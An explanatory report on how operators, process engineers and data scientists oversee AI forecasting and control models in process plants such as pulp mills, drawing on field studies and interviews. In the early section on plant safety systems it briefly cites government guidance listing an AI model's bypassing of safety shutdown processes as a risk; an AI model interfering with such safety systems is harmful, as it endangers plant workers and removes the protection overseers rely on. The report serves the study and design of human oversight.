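# Human oversight of AI decisions in industrial process engineering: operators, domain experts and AI specialists

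## Which AI decisions do people oversee in a process plant, and what does overseeing them involve?

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works, pulp mills, steelworks, cement plants and breweries, make their products by mixing, heating, reacting and separating materials rather than assembling parts. Automatic controllers have done most of the minute-to-minute work in these plants for decades. More recently, plants have added AI models that learn from plant records to predict product quality, recommend machine settings or, in some plants, change the settings themselves. People oversee these models by watching their output and stepping in when acting on it would do damage. The difficulty of this work depends mostly on how quickly the effects of a change appear and how much the model can do without a person's approval.

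### How a process plant runs

Sensors in the plant measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, typically every few seconds or faster. For each quantity that matters, someone chooses a setpoint, the value it should stay at. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares the sensor reading with the setpoint and adjusts a valve, pump or heater to reduce the difference. If a tank's setpoint is 80 degrees and the sensor reads 78, the controller opens the steam valve a little, takes another reading and adjusts again.

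Operators follow all this in shifts from a control room, on screens where they can also change a setpoint or take over a valve by hand. An alarm goes off when a reading crosses a limit that engineers set beforehand, and the operator then has to work out the cause and the remedy. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (2021), a paper on explainable AI (XAI) by Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, most of whom worked at the plant automation maker ABB, points out that many plants have several hundred signals available and that watching them is tiring. The paper also repeats an observation from earlier research that plants run largely by themselves while production is stable, but give operators very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, when operators have the most to decide.

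A separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, backs up the controllers. When a pressure or temperature passes a dangerous limit, it shuts the equipment down, whatever the controllers or the operator are doing. As long as no AI model can interfere with that system, a bad prediction will usually spoil product or waste energy before it endangers anyone, so plants need to prevent such interference. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government agencies, lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of bringing AI into a plant.

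People also take over when automation fails. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute NIST advises designing plants so that they can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation. That last step requires operators who still know how to run the process by hand.

### Why a slow process makes a prediction hard to check

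A pulp digester is the tall vessel in which a pulp mill cooks wood chips. Chips and a hot alkaline liquor go in at the top, and pulp comes out at the bottom. On the way down, the liquor dissolves most of the lignin, which binds the wood fibres together. The kappa number measures how much lignin is left. It is the digester's key process variable, the measurement that best shows whether the cook is on target. *A Review on the Modeling, Control and Diagnostics of Continuous Pulp Digesters* (Rahman, Avelin and Kyprianidis, 2020) explains that pulp with too high a kappa number clogs the screens and needs more bleaching chemicals later, and that too low a number means the liquor has also attacked the fibres, so the mill gets weaker pulp and less of it.

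Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, built a prototype display for this job, using data from a real digester. Process experts told them that the ideal kappa number is commonly 30, with some tolerance, and the researchers set the display's target zone at 27 to 32. In a hypothetical case, a model forecasts a kappa number of 34 in four hours. If the forecast is right, the operator should cook the pulp harder, for instance by raising the temperature. If the pulp was actually heading for 30, the extra heat will overcook it.

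Waiting for a measurement to confirm the forecast is a poor option. Operators make the main adjustments near the top of the digester, but kappa is measured at the outlet, and Rahman and colleagues put the time between the two at four to six hours. Each reading therefore reflects conditions from early in the shift or from the shift before. By the time a measured 34 confirms the forecast, the vessel holds several more hours' worth of uncorrected pulp. Part of what the model predicts may already be too late to correct when the forecast appears, because the pulp that will leave in four hours is at about the main point of adjustment by then, or past it.

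Acting on the forecast makes it hard to check whether the forecast was right. Suppose the operator raises the temperature and the pulp comes out at 30. To conclude that the forecast was right, the operator would need to know exactly how much difference the extra heat made and that nothing else changed in the meantime. Something else nearly always changes. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that varying wood chips alone account for 30 to 40% of the variability in the process.

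Even matching a forecast to the right batch of pulp takes some work. At a mill in Skutskär, Sweden, pulp spends about 48 hours in the various stages and passes through several buffer tanks. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes a model built solely to estimate how long pulp had stayed in one of those tanks, so that the mill could track each batch. This matters little on equipment that responds in seconds, because an operator can make a small change and see the result. The operator of a digester can't test a forecast that quickly and has to judge it on other grounds.

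### Three uses of AI, sorted by what is left to people

A 2021 table by Kotriwala and colleagues gives a useful snapshot of AI applications in the field at that time. It lists process monitoring, fault diagnosis, prediction of events such as foaming, predictive maintenance, and soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quality from other sensor readings. Operators appear as users of all five, and process engineers and automation engineers as users of two. The table was not meant to be systematic, and the researchers filled in many of the users from their own project experience. None of the five applications changes a setting. In most cases, they wrote, machine learning would highlight information or recommend a decision, and a person would remain responsible for making it. Some plants have since let a learned model run equipment directly.

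Models that only estimate or forecast, such as the one that produced the forecast of 34, leave people the most to do. Unger, a chemical manufacturer, judges its product partly by a neutralization number, which normally requires a slow laboratory analysis. *Towards the Automation of a Chemical Sulphonation Process with Machine Learning* (2020) describes how researchers trained several models on the plant's historical data to estimate that number from ordinary process readings. They saw potential in the results, but that is still short of a soft sensor in daily use. In other processes, there is no live figure without an estimate. Penicillin makers, for example, lack a reliable sensor for the concentration of penicillin in the tank. In both cases, a person still has to decide whether to believe the estimate and what, if anything, to do about it.

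Other models recommend an action that a person approves. CISA gives the example of a predictive maintenance model that recommends when to take equipment out of service, and that can read plant data but cannot write to the control system. For such passive systems, the agencies advise feeding the recommendations into the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. In the digester, such a model might recommend raising the cooking temperature by two degrees. The operator would then have to judge a remedy instead of devising one, which is a different skill, and an "accept" button makes it easy to approve the remedy without evaluating it.

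With closed-loop AI, the software changes setpoints or valves itself, and nobody approves each action. *Control of continuous digester kappa number using generalized model predictive control* (2024) describes a controller at a digester in Western Canada that uses the measured kappa number to adjust the heating automatically. It is a conventional controller built on a simple fitted model, and many engineers wouldn't call it AI, but operators have the same job as they would with a learned controller. They watch it and can override it, meaning reject or replace what it does. CISA urges caution with such active systems because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Kotriwala and colleagues call it a known problem that operators lose confidence in model-based controllers of this kind and switch them off.

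The three uses can involve the same model. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) illustrates this with a soft sensor that estimates the purity of a distillation column's top product. Engineers can display the estimate on a screen or feed it to an automatic controller that acts on it. Connecting that one signal to the controller doesn't change the model or its errors, but it removes the person who might have looked at the estimate before a valve moved.

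### What counts as oversight

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar held in Germany, defines human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, usually while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. The definition requires both monitoring and intervening, so reading the logs a year later does not count as oversight, and neither does switching off every model on principle without monitoring it.

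Researchers disagree about how broadly to define oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes engineering decisions and monitoring a system's performance, even when the same person does them alongside oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of the German seminar, includes developers who track a model over many cases and retrain it. The wider definition seems to fit a plant better. Models can drift, meaning they lose accuracy when the plant or its data change after training, and an operator can't fix that from the control room during a shift.

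On the wider version, three groups take part:

- Operators run a machine or watch a process from the control room during a shift.
- Domain experts are engineers who know the process in depth and design or improve it.
- AI specialists are the data scientists and machine-learning engineers who build, monitor and repair the model.

Operators, domain experts and AI specialists have different duties and knowledge. Researchers use these names loosely. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe the operators who tried their prototype as domain experts.

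### Four conditions for oversight to work

A person appointed to oversee an AI system may still be unable to do so. Langer and colleagues say effective oversight depends on four things, which Sterz and colleagues had earlier defined in detail: access to the relevant knowledge, power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. The list is based on conceptual argument rather than experiment, but people can use it to look for the cause when oversight fails.

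Access to knowledge means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see that something is wrong and which action would help. For the forecast of 34, the operator needs current readings, some idea of how the model has performed lately, and an understanding of what more heat would do to this pulp. Operators get much of this by comparing the present with the past, and an AI forecast shown only as a number gives them nothing to compare. Zhang and colleagues interviewed and observed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants, and found that the operators first plot related variables over roughly the last eight hours. If that doesn't explain a deviation, they go back weeks, months or even a year to find a similar situation and see what worked.

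An operator has power to change the outcome if their action makes a real difference. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. Timing can also limit this power. An operator with full authority over a digester's temperature has little power over pulp that has already passed the heaters, so a forecast with too short a horizon comes too late for them to change the outcome.

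Engineers who oversee a model need self-control, which means being able to choose an action, carry it out and keep paying attention. Exhaustion on a night shift undermines it, and so does boredom, which a good model makes worse. If the kappa forecasts have been right for three months, it is reasonable for a busy operator to look at something else, as Sterz and colleagues acknowledge, but the operator is then not paying attention when the model fails.

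An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and weighs it sensibly against the plant's other needs. Overseers rarely act in bad faith. More often, their job gives them conflicting goals, as when a mill rewards its operators for tonnes produced but the safe response to a doubtful forecast is to slow down. Paperwork can also discourage them from intervening. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may accept an output if they doubt they could justify rejecting it.

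Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. By that standard, an operator who could not have known that the forecast was wrong, or could not have changed the result, is not responsible for the bad pulp, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger from the organisation's side, where poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it, yet looks like human control from the outside.

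### Kinds of explanation

Most technical work on oversight addresses the knowledge condition by providing explanations with a model's output. Five terms come up often in this work. The figures in these examples, like the 34, are fictional.

- A local explanation accounts for one prediction: this forecast is high mainly because the cooking temperature dipped at three in the morning.
- A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall: across last year's forecasts, temperature and the amount of alkali mattered most.
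- Feature importance gives each input a score for how much it influenced the output, say 40% for cooking temperature and 25% for alkali.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for another prediction: with the temperature three degrees higher, the forecast would have been 31.
- A surrogate model is a simple model that specialists train to imitate a complex one so that people can read it, for example a short set of if-then rules that reproduces most of a neural network's kappa forecasts.

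Kotriwala and colleagues expected local explanations to matter most in plants because users often have little time and are dealing with a single prediction. They proposed this as a thesis for others to test.

All five describe the model, and the plant may behave differently. This is easiest to forget with feature importance. A reading from the spent cooking liquor might score highly because it rises and falls with the kappa number, yet changing that reading would do nothing to the pulp. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, observes that operators think in terms of causes, whereas importance scores often rest on correlations. An operator who adjusts the top-scoring input may be changing the wrong variable, and in a digester nobody will find out for four to six hours.

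## How is responsibility divided among operators, domain experts and AI specialists?

Plants divide the checking of an AI model among people who see different parts of the problem. Two groups of researchers working with manufacturers describe roughly the same division: operators judge single outputs, domain experts judge whether what the model has learned fits the process, and AI specialists repair the model. This division describes duties better than it describes people. A process engineer would probably notice that a reading from the spent liquor can't change the pulp, and a data scientist would know that importance scores don't show causes, but neither is likely to be in the control room at night when an operator has to decide whether to act on a forecast. The operator may then have to answer for an error that only someone else could have seen.

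### Three user types from a forging project

*On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, by Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer (2023), gives the clearest account of this division. They were designing a tool that suggests machine settings for a batch of material and predicts how the batch will turn out, as part of a research project on forging aerospace components. Hoffer worked at voestalpine BÖHLER Aerospace, an Austrian company.

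In one division of responsibility, the machine operator works on one process step, has little time and only needs to catch obvious blunders. The domain expert, called the "field expert", has more time, checks the model's knowledge of the process and catches finer errors as well as blunders. The AI expert finds out why a prediction was wrong to fix the model.

The researchers grade errors by what happens to the part. The company can repair the part after an inaccuracy, but has to discard it and sell it at a loss after a mistake. After a blunder, the part may not be worth selling. They use the same three words for wrong predictions, which is a bit awkward because obvious errors and expensive errors can be different. In the pulp digester, any operator would reject a forecast kappa number of 90. A forecast of 34 for pulp that is heading for 30 looks ordinary but is costly to act on. If operators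 only have to catch the obvious errors, someone else has to catch the plausible ones, usually later.

Elsewhere in the paper, the AI expert creates the model, the field expert verifies its output, and the operator "will only want to use the model that can be trusted". On that description, the operator does little checking and mostly relies on checks that other people have already made.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for the three types is thin. Mendoza and colleagues derived them from "numerous talks" with their business partners and don't say how many people they talked to. They showed the partners new designs for almost a year, every two weeks during the first six months, and another partner interviewed prospective users. They also write that the same types appear in most projects of this kind, but they base this on talks with the same partners. They had proposed but not yet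 run an experiment to test whether each type benefits from its own explanations. The types are a sensible working division from people who knew one project well, but other plants may divide the work differently.

### What people at a plastics manufacturer said

In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) asked about these duties more systematically at REHAU, an international plastics manufacturer. The company planned a model to recommend settings for extruders, which melt plastic granules and press the melt into shape. Eight adjustable parameters affect the pressure in the extruder, and their effects are far from proportional, so finding good settings takes experience.

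After a pilot interview with the director of REHAU's Smart Factory department, the researchers interviewed four people for about 45 minutes each:

- a process engineer who supervised the production of edge bands, the plastic strips that cover the edges of furniture boards
- the head of recycling and plant optimisation in the window branch
- the head of the company's data lab
- a member of the data lab who kept its systems running

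None of the four was working as an operator, though the first two had started out as operators. The researchers asked all four to answer for operators as well as for themselves.

Heider and colleagues list duties similar to those in the forging project, but also give the order in which people get involved. An operator with a problem first asks the colleague on the next line, then the team leader, then a process engineer. Process engineers also choose the settings for new materials and products. Data scientists select the data, check that sensor readings are correct and decide which machines can share a model. The data science team is responsible if the model performs badly.

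The interviewees disagreed about who would want to examine the model as a whole. The director thought it might be only data scientists. The process engineer expected process engineers to want to as well, and suggested a limit of 15 to 20 if-then rules so that they could still read it. If only data scientists study the whole model, nobody with deep knowledge of extrusion checks what it has learned. The head of the data lab wanted process engineers involved early for a similar reason, to keep the model from relying on correlations that aren't causal.

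They also described operators differently. The process engineer said operators would trust the model more if they knew which lines and products had supplied the data and who had built it. The head from the window branch thought operators would simply accept its suggestions as long as these were correct. Heider and colleagues concluded that operators in edge band production want explanations much more often than those in the window plant. They suspect the work explains this, since one operator in the window plant may run several lines at once. That is plausible, but only one former operator spoke for each plant, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the plants or from the two people.

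The process engineer and the two data lab employees each preferred the kind of model that their own group could check. The engineer believed that operators would give up a little accuracy for a model they could follow. The data lab employees would replace a readable model with an opaque one if the readable one was substantially worse and the opaque one had passed rigorous statistical tests.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got, though designers of explanations tend to assume that every group wants them. Most of the 18 came from defence, intelligence or legal work and none from a process plant, so the proportion may well differ among operators. People in different roles often wanted the same thing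 explained in the same way, and many preferred talking to a developer they trusted to reading another prepared explanation. The interviewees also spoke more often about what other people needed explained than about their own needs, which is a reason for caution about the REHAU interviews, where everything about operators came from people in other jobs.

### Which errors each group can see

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers that work at different speeds. In real-time oversight, someone stops, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people study many outputs, often over days or weeks, and then retrain the model or change how others use it. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties.

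The worked examples for these layers come from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, so applying them to a process plant takes some interpretation. Operators mostly do real-time oversight and AI specialists mostly do systemic oversight. Domain experts do both, because they help with problems during a shift and also review how the process behaves over longer periods. In the air traffic example, experienced controllers look for AI errors that recur across parts of the airspace, and engineers turn the controllers' reports into technical specifications for the developers. A process engineer is the obvious person to do this in a plant.

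The slower layer is needed because an operator sees too few forecasts in one shift to detect a small, persistent error. Suppose a digester model forecasts the kappa number every four hours and typically misses the measured value by about three points in either direction. Then the mill switches to a new supply of wood chips, and the forecasts also start to run two points too high on average. An operator on an eight-hour shift sees two forecasts. A forecast that is two points too high is within the model's usual error, so the operator has no reason to suspect the model.

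An AI specialist can average the errors of 50 forecasts, a little over eight days' worth. If the random errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the uncertainty in the average falls to 3/√50, or about 0.4 points. An average error of two points is then easy to detect. The specialist has to allow for changes that operators made in response to the forecasts, since those changes also affected the measured values.

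The table applies the same reasoning to all three groups. The duties largely follow Mendoza et al. and Heider et al. The times and blind spots are estimates based on the information each group normally has, and they will vary between plants.

| | Operators | Domain experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision owned | Whether to act on this output now | Whether the model fits the process, and for which products and conditions | Whether to retrain, repair or withdraw the model |
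| Time available | Seconds to minutes, alongside other work | Minutes when called to a problem, otherwise hours or days | Days or weeks |
| Errors they can see | Outputs that clash with current readings or with something that just happened on the line | Relationships that contradict the chemistry or physics | Bias, drift and faulty data that show up across many outputs |
| Errors they cannot easily see | A small, steady bias, or a plausible forecast that is wrong | Faults in the code or in the handling of the data | Relationships that fit the data but make no physical sense, and events that nobody recorded |
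| Power to act | Reject the output, change a setpoint, call for help | Change standard settings and operating limits, ask for changes to the model | Change the model, but usually not the process |

The slower groups miss things too. If a screen in the digester clogs for an hour and the operator clears it without making a note, an AI specialist who reviews the data two weeks later will find a strange forecast but not its cause, which only the operator knows.

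The groups therefore have to pass on what they notice, which takes time. Mendoza and colleagues describe a case at the carmaker Volvo, which had three repair lines, each more specialised than the last. Workers on the less specialised lines kept misjudging how difficult a repair was and passing it on, which created a bottleneck. Process engineers could become a similar bottleneck if operators sent them every forecast that looked slightly odd.

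### Roles, expertise and individual people

The table describes roles, and people often hold more than one. At REHAU, team leaders are often trained process engineers who used to be operators, and process engineers in the plants often manage a section as well. All but two of the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed had experience in more than one role. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, the same person can both use a model and oversee it.

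Someone with two roles may recognise more kinds of error but has no extra time to look for them. The roles can also conflict. A process engineer who manages a section and is responsible for its output has a reason to keep the line running when the model needs checking.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) groups users by their expertise in data analysis, into domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. In a plant, this would put most operators and many process engineers in the same group, since both know the process and may know little about machine learning. It would hide the fact that an operator controls the equipment directly and has a few minutes to decide, while an engineer may have several days but no direct control.

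*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI, which seems more useful here. A process engineer might be strong in the first two but weak in AI. According to the survey, people with more domain knowledge rely less on local explanations because they can often decide from the raw data. The survey treats knowledge of AI separately because people who understand how models work and where they fail may rely on them differently.

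To catch an error, a person needs the expertise to recognise it and a role in which they would see it. Their role also determines what they can do about it. An operator who takes a course in machine learning still can't retrain the model during a shift, and a data scientist with a chemistry degree still isn't in the control room to see the error.

The two former operators at REHAU said operators varied more than any other group in whether they wanted explanations, and that this depended mostly on attitude and motivation. Experience also matters, since new operators often need help, whereas those with more than ten years on the job rarely ask anyone. The director expected experienced operators to ignore the model completely, but three of the later interviewees thought very experienced people might want more detail, to understand how the model had found something they had missed.

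If the director is right, newcomers, who are the least able to judge the recommendations, will look at more of them than the operators who are best at spotting bad ones. The head from the window branch expected newcomers to like the model because they would no longer have to disturb a colleague or supervisor. But that colleague also served as a check, since someone with fifteen years on the next line might have known that the advice was wrong for that material.

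The process engineer objected that tailoring explanations to each operator would make things much harder for the team leaders and engineers who come to help. Mendoza and colleagues want to tailor explanations by role, which should cause less trouble, but an engineer called to the line would still need to see what the operator saw.

### Duties outside the three groups

Production managers are responsible for the whole plant's output. The REHAU interviewees expected them to care more about how well the model performs over its lifetime than about single predictions. Managers also have a large influence on oversight even if they never look at the model, because staffing and production targets determine how much time anyone has to check it.

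Maintenance technicians calibrate the sensors. If a temperature sensor reads two degrees low, the model, the controller and the operator all use the same wrong number, and retraining the model won't fix the sensor. Safety engineers have to keep models away from the separate shutdown system.

When a vendor supplies the model, the AI specialists may work for another company. The plant's staff may then notice that the forecasts are biased but be unable to correct them. Hoffman and colleagues found that trust in a system depended partly on trust in the people selling it. One interviewee recalled that contractors "promise us the world" and that some of their tools did very little. Another complained that companies pushing AI didn't want to talk about its limitations.

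Interviewees also told Hoffman and colleagues that the work of fitting a new tool into an organisation tends to fall on operators, so they can acquire a duty that nobody planned for. They may still have little say over the tool. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) surveyed research on systems that monitor workers and adapt their tasks, and found that workers almost never take part in the adaptation. Those systems deal with matters such as fatigue and scheduling, though, so the finding may not apply to process models.

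### When the operator gets the blame

At the mill with the new wood chips, the model's forecasts now run two points too high. One night, it forecasts 34. The operator checks the current readings, finds nothing strange and raises the temperature. The pulp was actually heading for 32, within the target zone, so the extra heat leaves it overcooked and weak. The next morning, a manager sees in the log that the operator accepted the forecast and made the change.

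An AI specialist could have found the bias by averaging a week of errors. A process engineer who knew about the new chips could have warned that the model hadn't been trained on similar wood. The operator had one plausible number and a few minutes, so by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the operator isn't responsible for the bad pulp.

Operators can still easily end up with the blame. At REHAU, operators are responsible for smooth production and data scientists for a badly performing model. Under that arrangement, a spoiled batch looks like a production failure at first, and like a model failure only when someone compares many batches. By then the manager may have closed the matter. Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility can shift in this way from designers or organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

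The operator is sometimes to blame. If the shift notes mentioned the new chips, or if the last five forecasts had all come out high, the operator had a reason to call someone. Holding operators responsible for the result probably makes them pay more attention to errors they can see. But when an error isn't visible to them, the threat of blame doesn't help them tell a good forecast from a bad one, and their safest response may be to ignore the model altogether, even when it is right.

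Making everyone responsible can diffuse responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found with the two designated overseers in their hiring example. In the mill, the operators might assume that the data team is watching for bias while the data team waits for the operators to complain.

It would be better to name one person who compares forecasts with measurements every week and can suspend the model. If a bias then goes unnoticed for a month, it is clear whose job it was to find it. That person should also give the results to the operators. An operator who knows that the forecasts have been two points too high since the new chips arrived can read a forecast of 34 as roughly 32 and leave the temperature alone.

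## What do operators need in order to judge a model's output during a shift?

Operators work out where a process is heading by comparing sensor trends and, if that isn't enough, looking for a similar situation in the past. When researchers in Sweden gave fourteen operators an AI forecast with explanations, most relied on this method and ignored the explanations. A useful display would support this method and add information that sensor trends don't show, such as how far off the model's recent forecasts have been and what the model can't measure.

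### How operators judge a process without a model

The most detailed account is Zhang and colleagues' field study of ten Swedish control-room operators. Between autumn 2022 and spring 2023, the researchers spent about an hour with each operator during an active shift, watching and asking questions.

When the process becomes unstable, these operators have to work out whether the key process variable will stay within its desired range and, if it won't, which adjustment will bring it back. They plot that variable on one graph with the variables that affect it, covering up to the past eight hours. If one of the variables that affect it shows an obvious deviation, that is probably the cause. Eight hours suits a digester because it is long enough to show both a change near the top and its effect on the kappa number at the outlet.

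If the recent trends aren't enough to judge the output, operators keep the same variables on the screen and search older records for a similar pattern, to see what someone did about it and how that turned out. They also do this when nothing is wrong, to find better settings.

The method can fail because two situations can produce the same curves for different reasons, and operators who later tried a display of similar past situations asked for more context about each one. But it gives an operator a possible cause and a remedy that has worked before. An AI forecast of 34 provides neither, and most of the ten operators knew nothing beforehand about how a model might calculate such a number.

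### A test with fourteen operators

Researchers in the same project built a forecasting dashboard and tested it with eight operators from copper flotation and six from pulp production. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson et al., 2024) reports what the operators said in interviews. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang et al., 2024) describes the test procedure and how well it worked.

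Flotation separates copper minerals from ground ore. Air bubbles rise through a tank of ore and water, the minerals stick to them, and the froth carries the minerals off. Operators adjust the reagents, the chemicals that make this happen. Like digester operators, they have to wait to see the effect of a change.

For each plant, the researchers trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer on historical data. This is a neural network that takes in the recent history of many sensors and forecasts one variable several steps ahead. Along with the forecast, it produces weights that indicate how much each input counted and which moments in the recent past counted most. The dashboard had four parts:

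- a graph of the key process variable and its forecast
- a precision view, which used past forecasts to indicate how probable the current one was
- a matrix of feature importance scores
- graphs of individual sensors, which the operator could open to see their values and the weight the model gave to each moment

For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room, with one operator and two researchers. The operators had never seen the dashboard. The researchers revealed one part at a time and asked the operator to describe it aloud. Brorsson and colleagues point out that they could have missed some misunderstandings if they had explained everything first.

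In the next test, a researcher covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operator to point to where it would be, using everything else on the screen. An operator who understands why the model produces its forecasts should be able to do this from the explanations. Only 4 of 13 operators used the explanations at all (2 of 7 from the pulp process and 2 of 6 from flotation), and all four had shown a better grasp of them earlier in the session. These group sizes don't match the paper's participant list, which has six pulp and eight mining operators. The researchers may have swapped the labels and left out one mining operator, which wouldn't change the total of 4 out of 13.

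The other nine read the sensors they normally rely on and estimated where the process was going. Brorsson and colleagues see this as a problem with the test, because an operator who knows the plant well can guess the forecast without understanding the model. If the pulp is heading for 34 and the model forecasts 34, an operator who predicts the process correctly will also match the model's forecast. The researchers recommend including a balanced share of incorrect forecasts, so that predicting the model and predicting the process give different results.

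What the nine did is still useful for oversight. An operator who estimates 30 before seeing the model's 34 has an independent check and knows that something needs a closer look. The estimate doesn't show whether the operator or the model is right, and it doesn't help if both rely on the same faulty sensor. Neither paper reports how accurate these estimates were.

The dashboard made even the familiar method difficult. All eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed. The researchers learned only after a series of follow-up questions that some sensors the operators usually check weren't on the screen. Operators in both plants also had to find a sensor, memorise its values and scroll to the next one, when they would normally plot the sensors together.

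When a sensor is missing from the screen, the operator needs to know whether the model uses it, and can't tell this from the empty space. If the model doesn't use it, the operator may know something relevant that the forecast leaves out, which is a good reason to doubt the forecast. If the model does use it, the operator is seeing only part of what went into the forecast.

### How operators misread the explanations

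Many operators with little knowledge of AI took an important input to be a cause of the forecast change. Some in the pulp mill couldn't understand why kappa was an important input for forecasting kappa. The last few readings are often a good guide to the next one, but kappa doesn't cause itself, so its high score makes no sense to someone looking for causes. This misreading can lead operators to adjust the wrong variable or to dismiss a sound forecast because its inputs look absurd. Other operators understood the scores but disagreed with how the model ranked the inputs.

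Some operators misread the precision view, which used quartiles to divide past results into four equal groups. They took the ranges it showed for the limits within which copper recovery or kappa should stay. For example, a digester display might show a band from 32 to 36 around a forecast of 34 because half of the past forecasts were that close to the actual value. An operator who takes the band for an operating limit will conclude that 34 is fine and do nothing, although it is above the target zone, which ends at 32.

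Even after the researchers explained the ranges, operators generally didn't use them to judge the model's output. Zhang and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which people judged explanations by usefulness, relevance and cause more than by probability. A later flotation dashboard from the same project showed an uncertainty band, and the EXPLAIN project's guidebook reports that operators again varied in how well they understood it. A phrase such as "usually within 3 points" might be harder to mistake for a limit, but that would need testing.

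The most worrying misunderstanding was about what the model could do, which was only to analyse data and make forecasts. Most operators in both plants thought it adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results, and a few thought it could act on the process directly, by changing the reagents in flotation or the H-factor (a combined measure of cooking time and temperature) in the digester. The mistake is understandable in a plant full of automatic controllers, but an operator who sees a forecast of 34 and assumes the system is already adding heat has no reason to act, so nobody corrects the pulp. Zhang and colleagues also worry that operators might be afraid to give feedback on a forecast if they think doing so could disturb the process.

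The flotation model's inputs included an encoded day of the month, and operators couldn't see why. The date has no effect on copper ore, but it might stand in for something that follows the calendar, such as a maintenance schedule. It might also reflect a coincidence in the training data that won't hold next year. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such inputs may be inappropriate for users with little experience of machine learning. Removing them from the screen would make it easier to read, but it would also remove a clue that the model has learned something odd. An engineer should therefore find out which explanation is right before operators start using the forecasts.

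Feature importance can still be useful for some jobs. The EXPLAIN guidebook describes a dashboard that flags unusual sensor readings at a German power plant. Operators rated feature importance as its most helpful part. The guidebook doesn't give the number of participants, but it offers a convincing explanation, which is that the scores would help direct a field operator to the fault. For that job, the score only has to point to the right piece of equipment. A digester operator deciding whether to add heat needs to know what the heat will do, which the score doesn't show.

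### Causes that the model can't measure

The Swedish operators tried a prototype for one session, whereas Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Process Control*, studied a service in daily use at the wastewater plant of a Finnish cardboard factory. The service shows chemical levels and recommends dosing changes. Only two operators run the plant, and the researchers interviewed both of them before they started using the service and again after a few months.

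The two operators didn't fully trust the recommendations and treated the service as one source of information among several, because the effect of a chemical took time to appear in the data, dirt collected on the instruments, and the weather affected the outdoor pools. The service also seemed to be based on a single normal way of running the process, so its information became imprecise whenever staff deliberately changed something. The operators had to notice that something was wrong, trace the cause and talk to people elsewhere in the factory. They also learned that incorrect network addresses, for instance after a software update, could change the values the service proposed.

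A list of important features would show none of this. A sensor can have a high importance score, and that score will look the same after the sensor gets dirty. Knowing the plant well helped these operators pick out the readings that were still reliable. Colour coding helped inexperienced users most, while experienced ones needed more information about what lay behind the values. Two people are too few to show how typical this is, but they had used the service on real shifts, so their experience is more informative than a first impression.

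In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says that if nobody can explain what a system is doing, "the operator is obligated to turn it off". He also worries that an operator might carry out a recommendation without finding out why the unit is underperforming. A restricted heat exchanger, a plugging instrument and a change in feed quality can all reduce output, but each has different consequences downstream.

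In the same article, the human factors engineer Dave Strobhar recalls two operators on the same type of unit, both with a conventional automatic controller. When a fan belt broke on a cooler, one operator realised that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. That operator adjusted the controller's model by hand to hold the feed steady and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator experienced a feed cut and could say only that the controller had done it. This is one consultant's anecdote, but it describes the relevant skill well. The first operator needed to know that the controller responded to temperature and had no information about the belt, but not how it did its calculations.

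### How much explanation fits into a shift

An operator dealing with several alarms won't study a matrix of scores. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations written for a system that recommends the pressure and speed of large rolls that crush ore. Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine reviewed the explanations, and all three wanted the recommendation first. They skipped the detailed breakdowns, did not find raw importance scores useful and preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". The feedback was informal and none of the three was an operator, but operators in the middle of a shift are unlikely to have more patience for detail.

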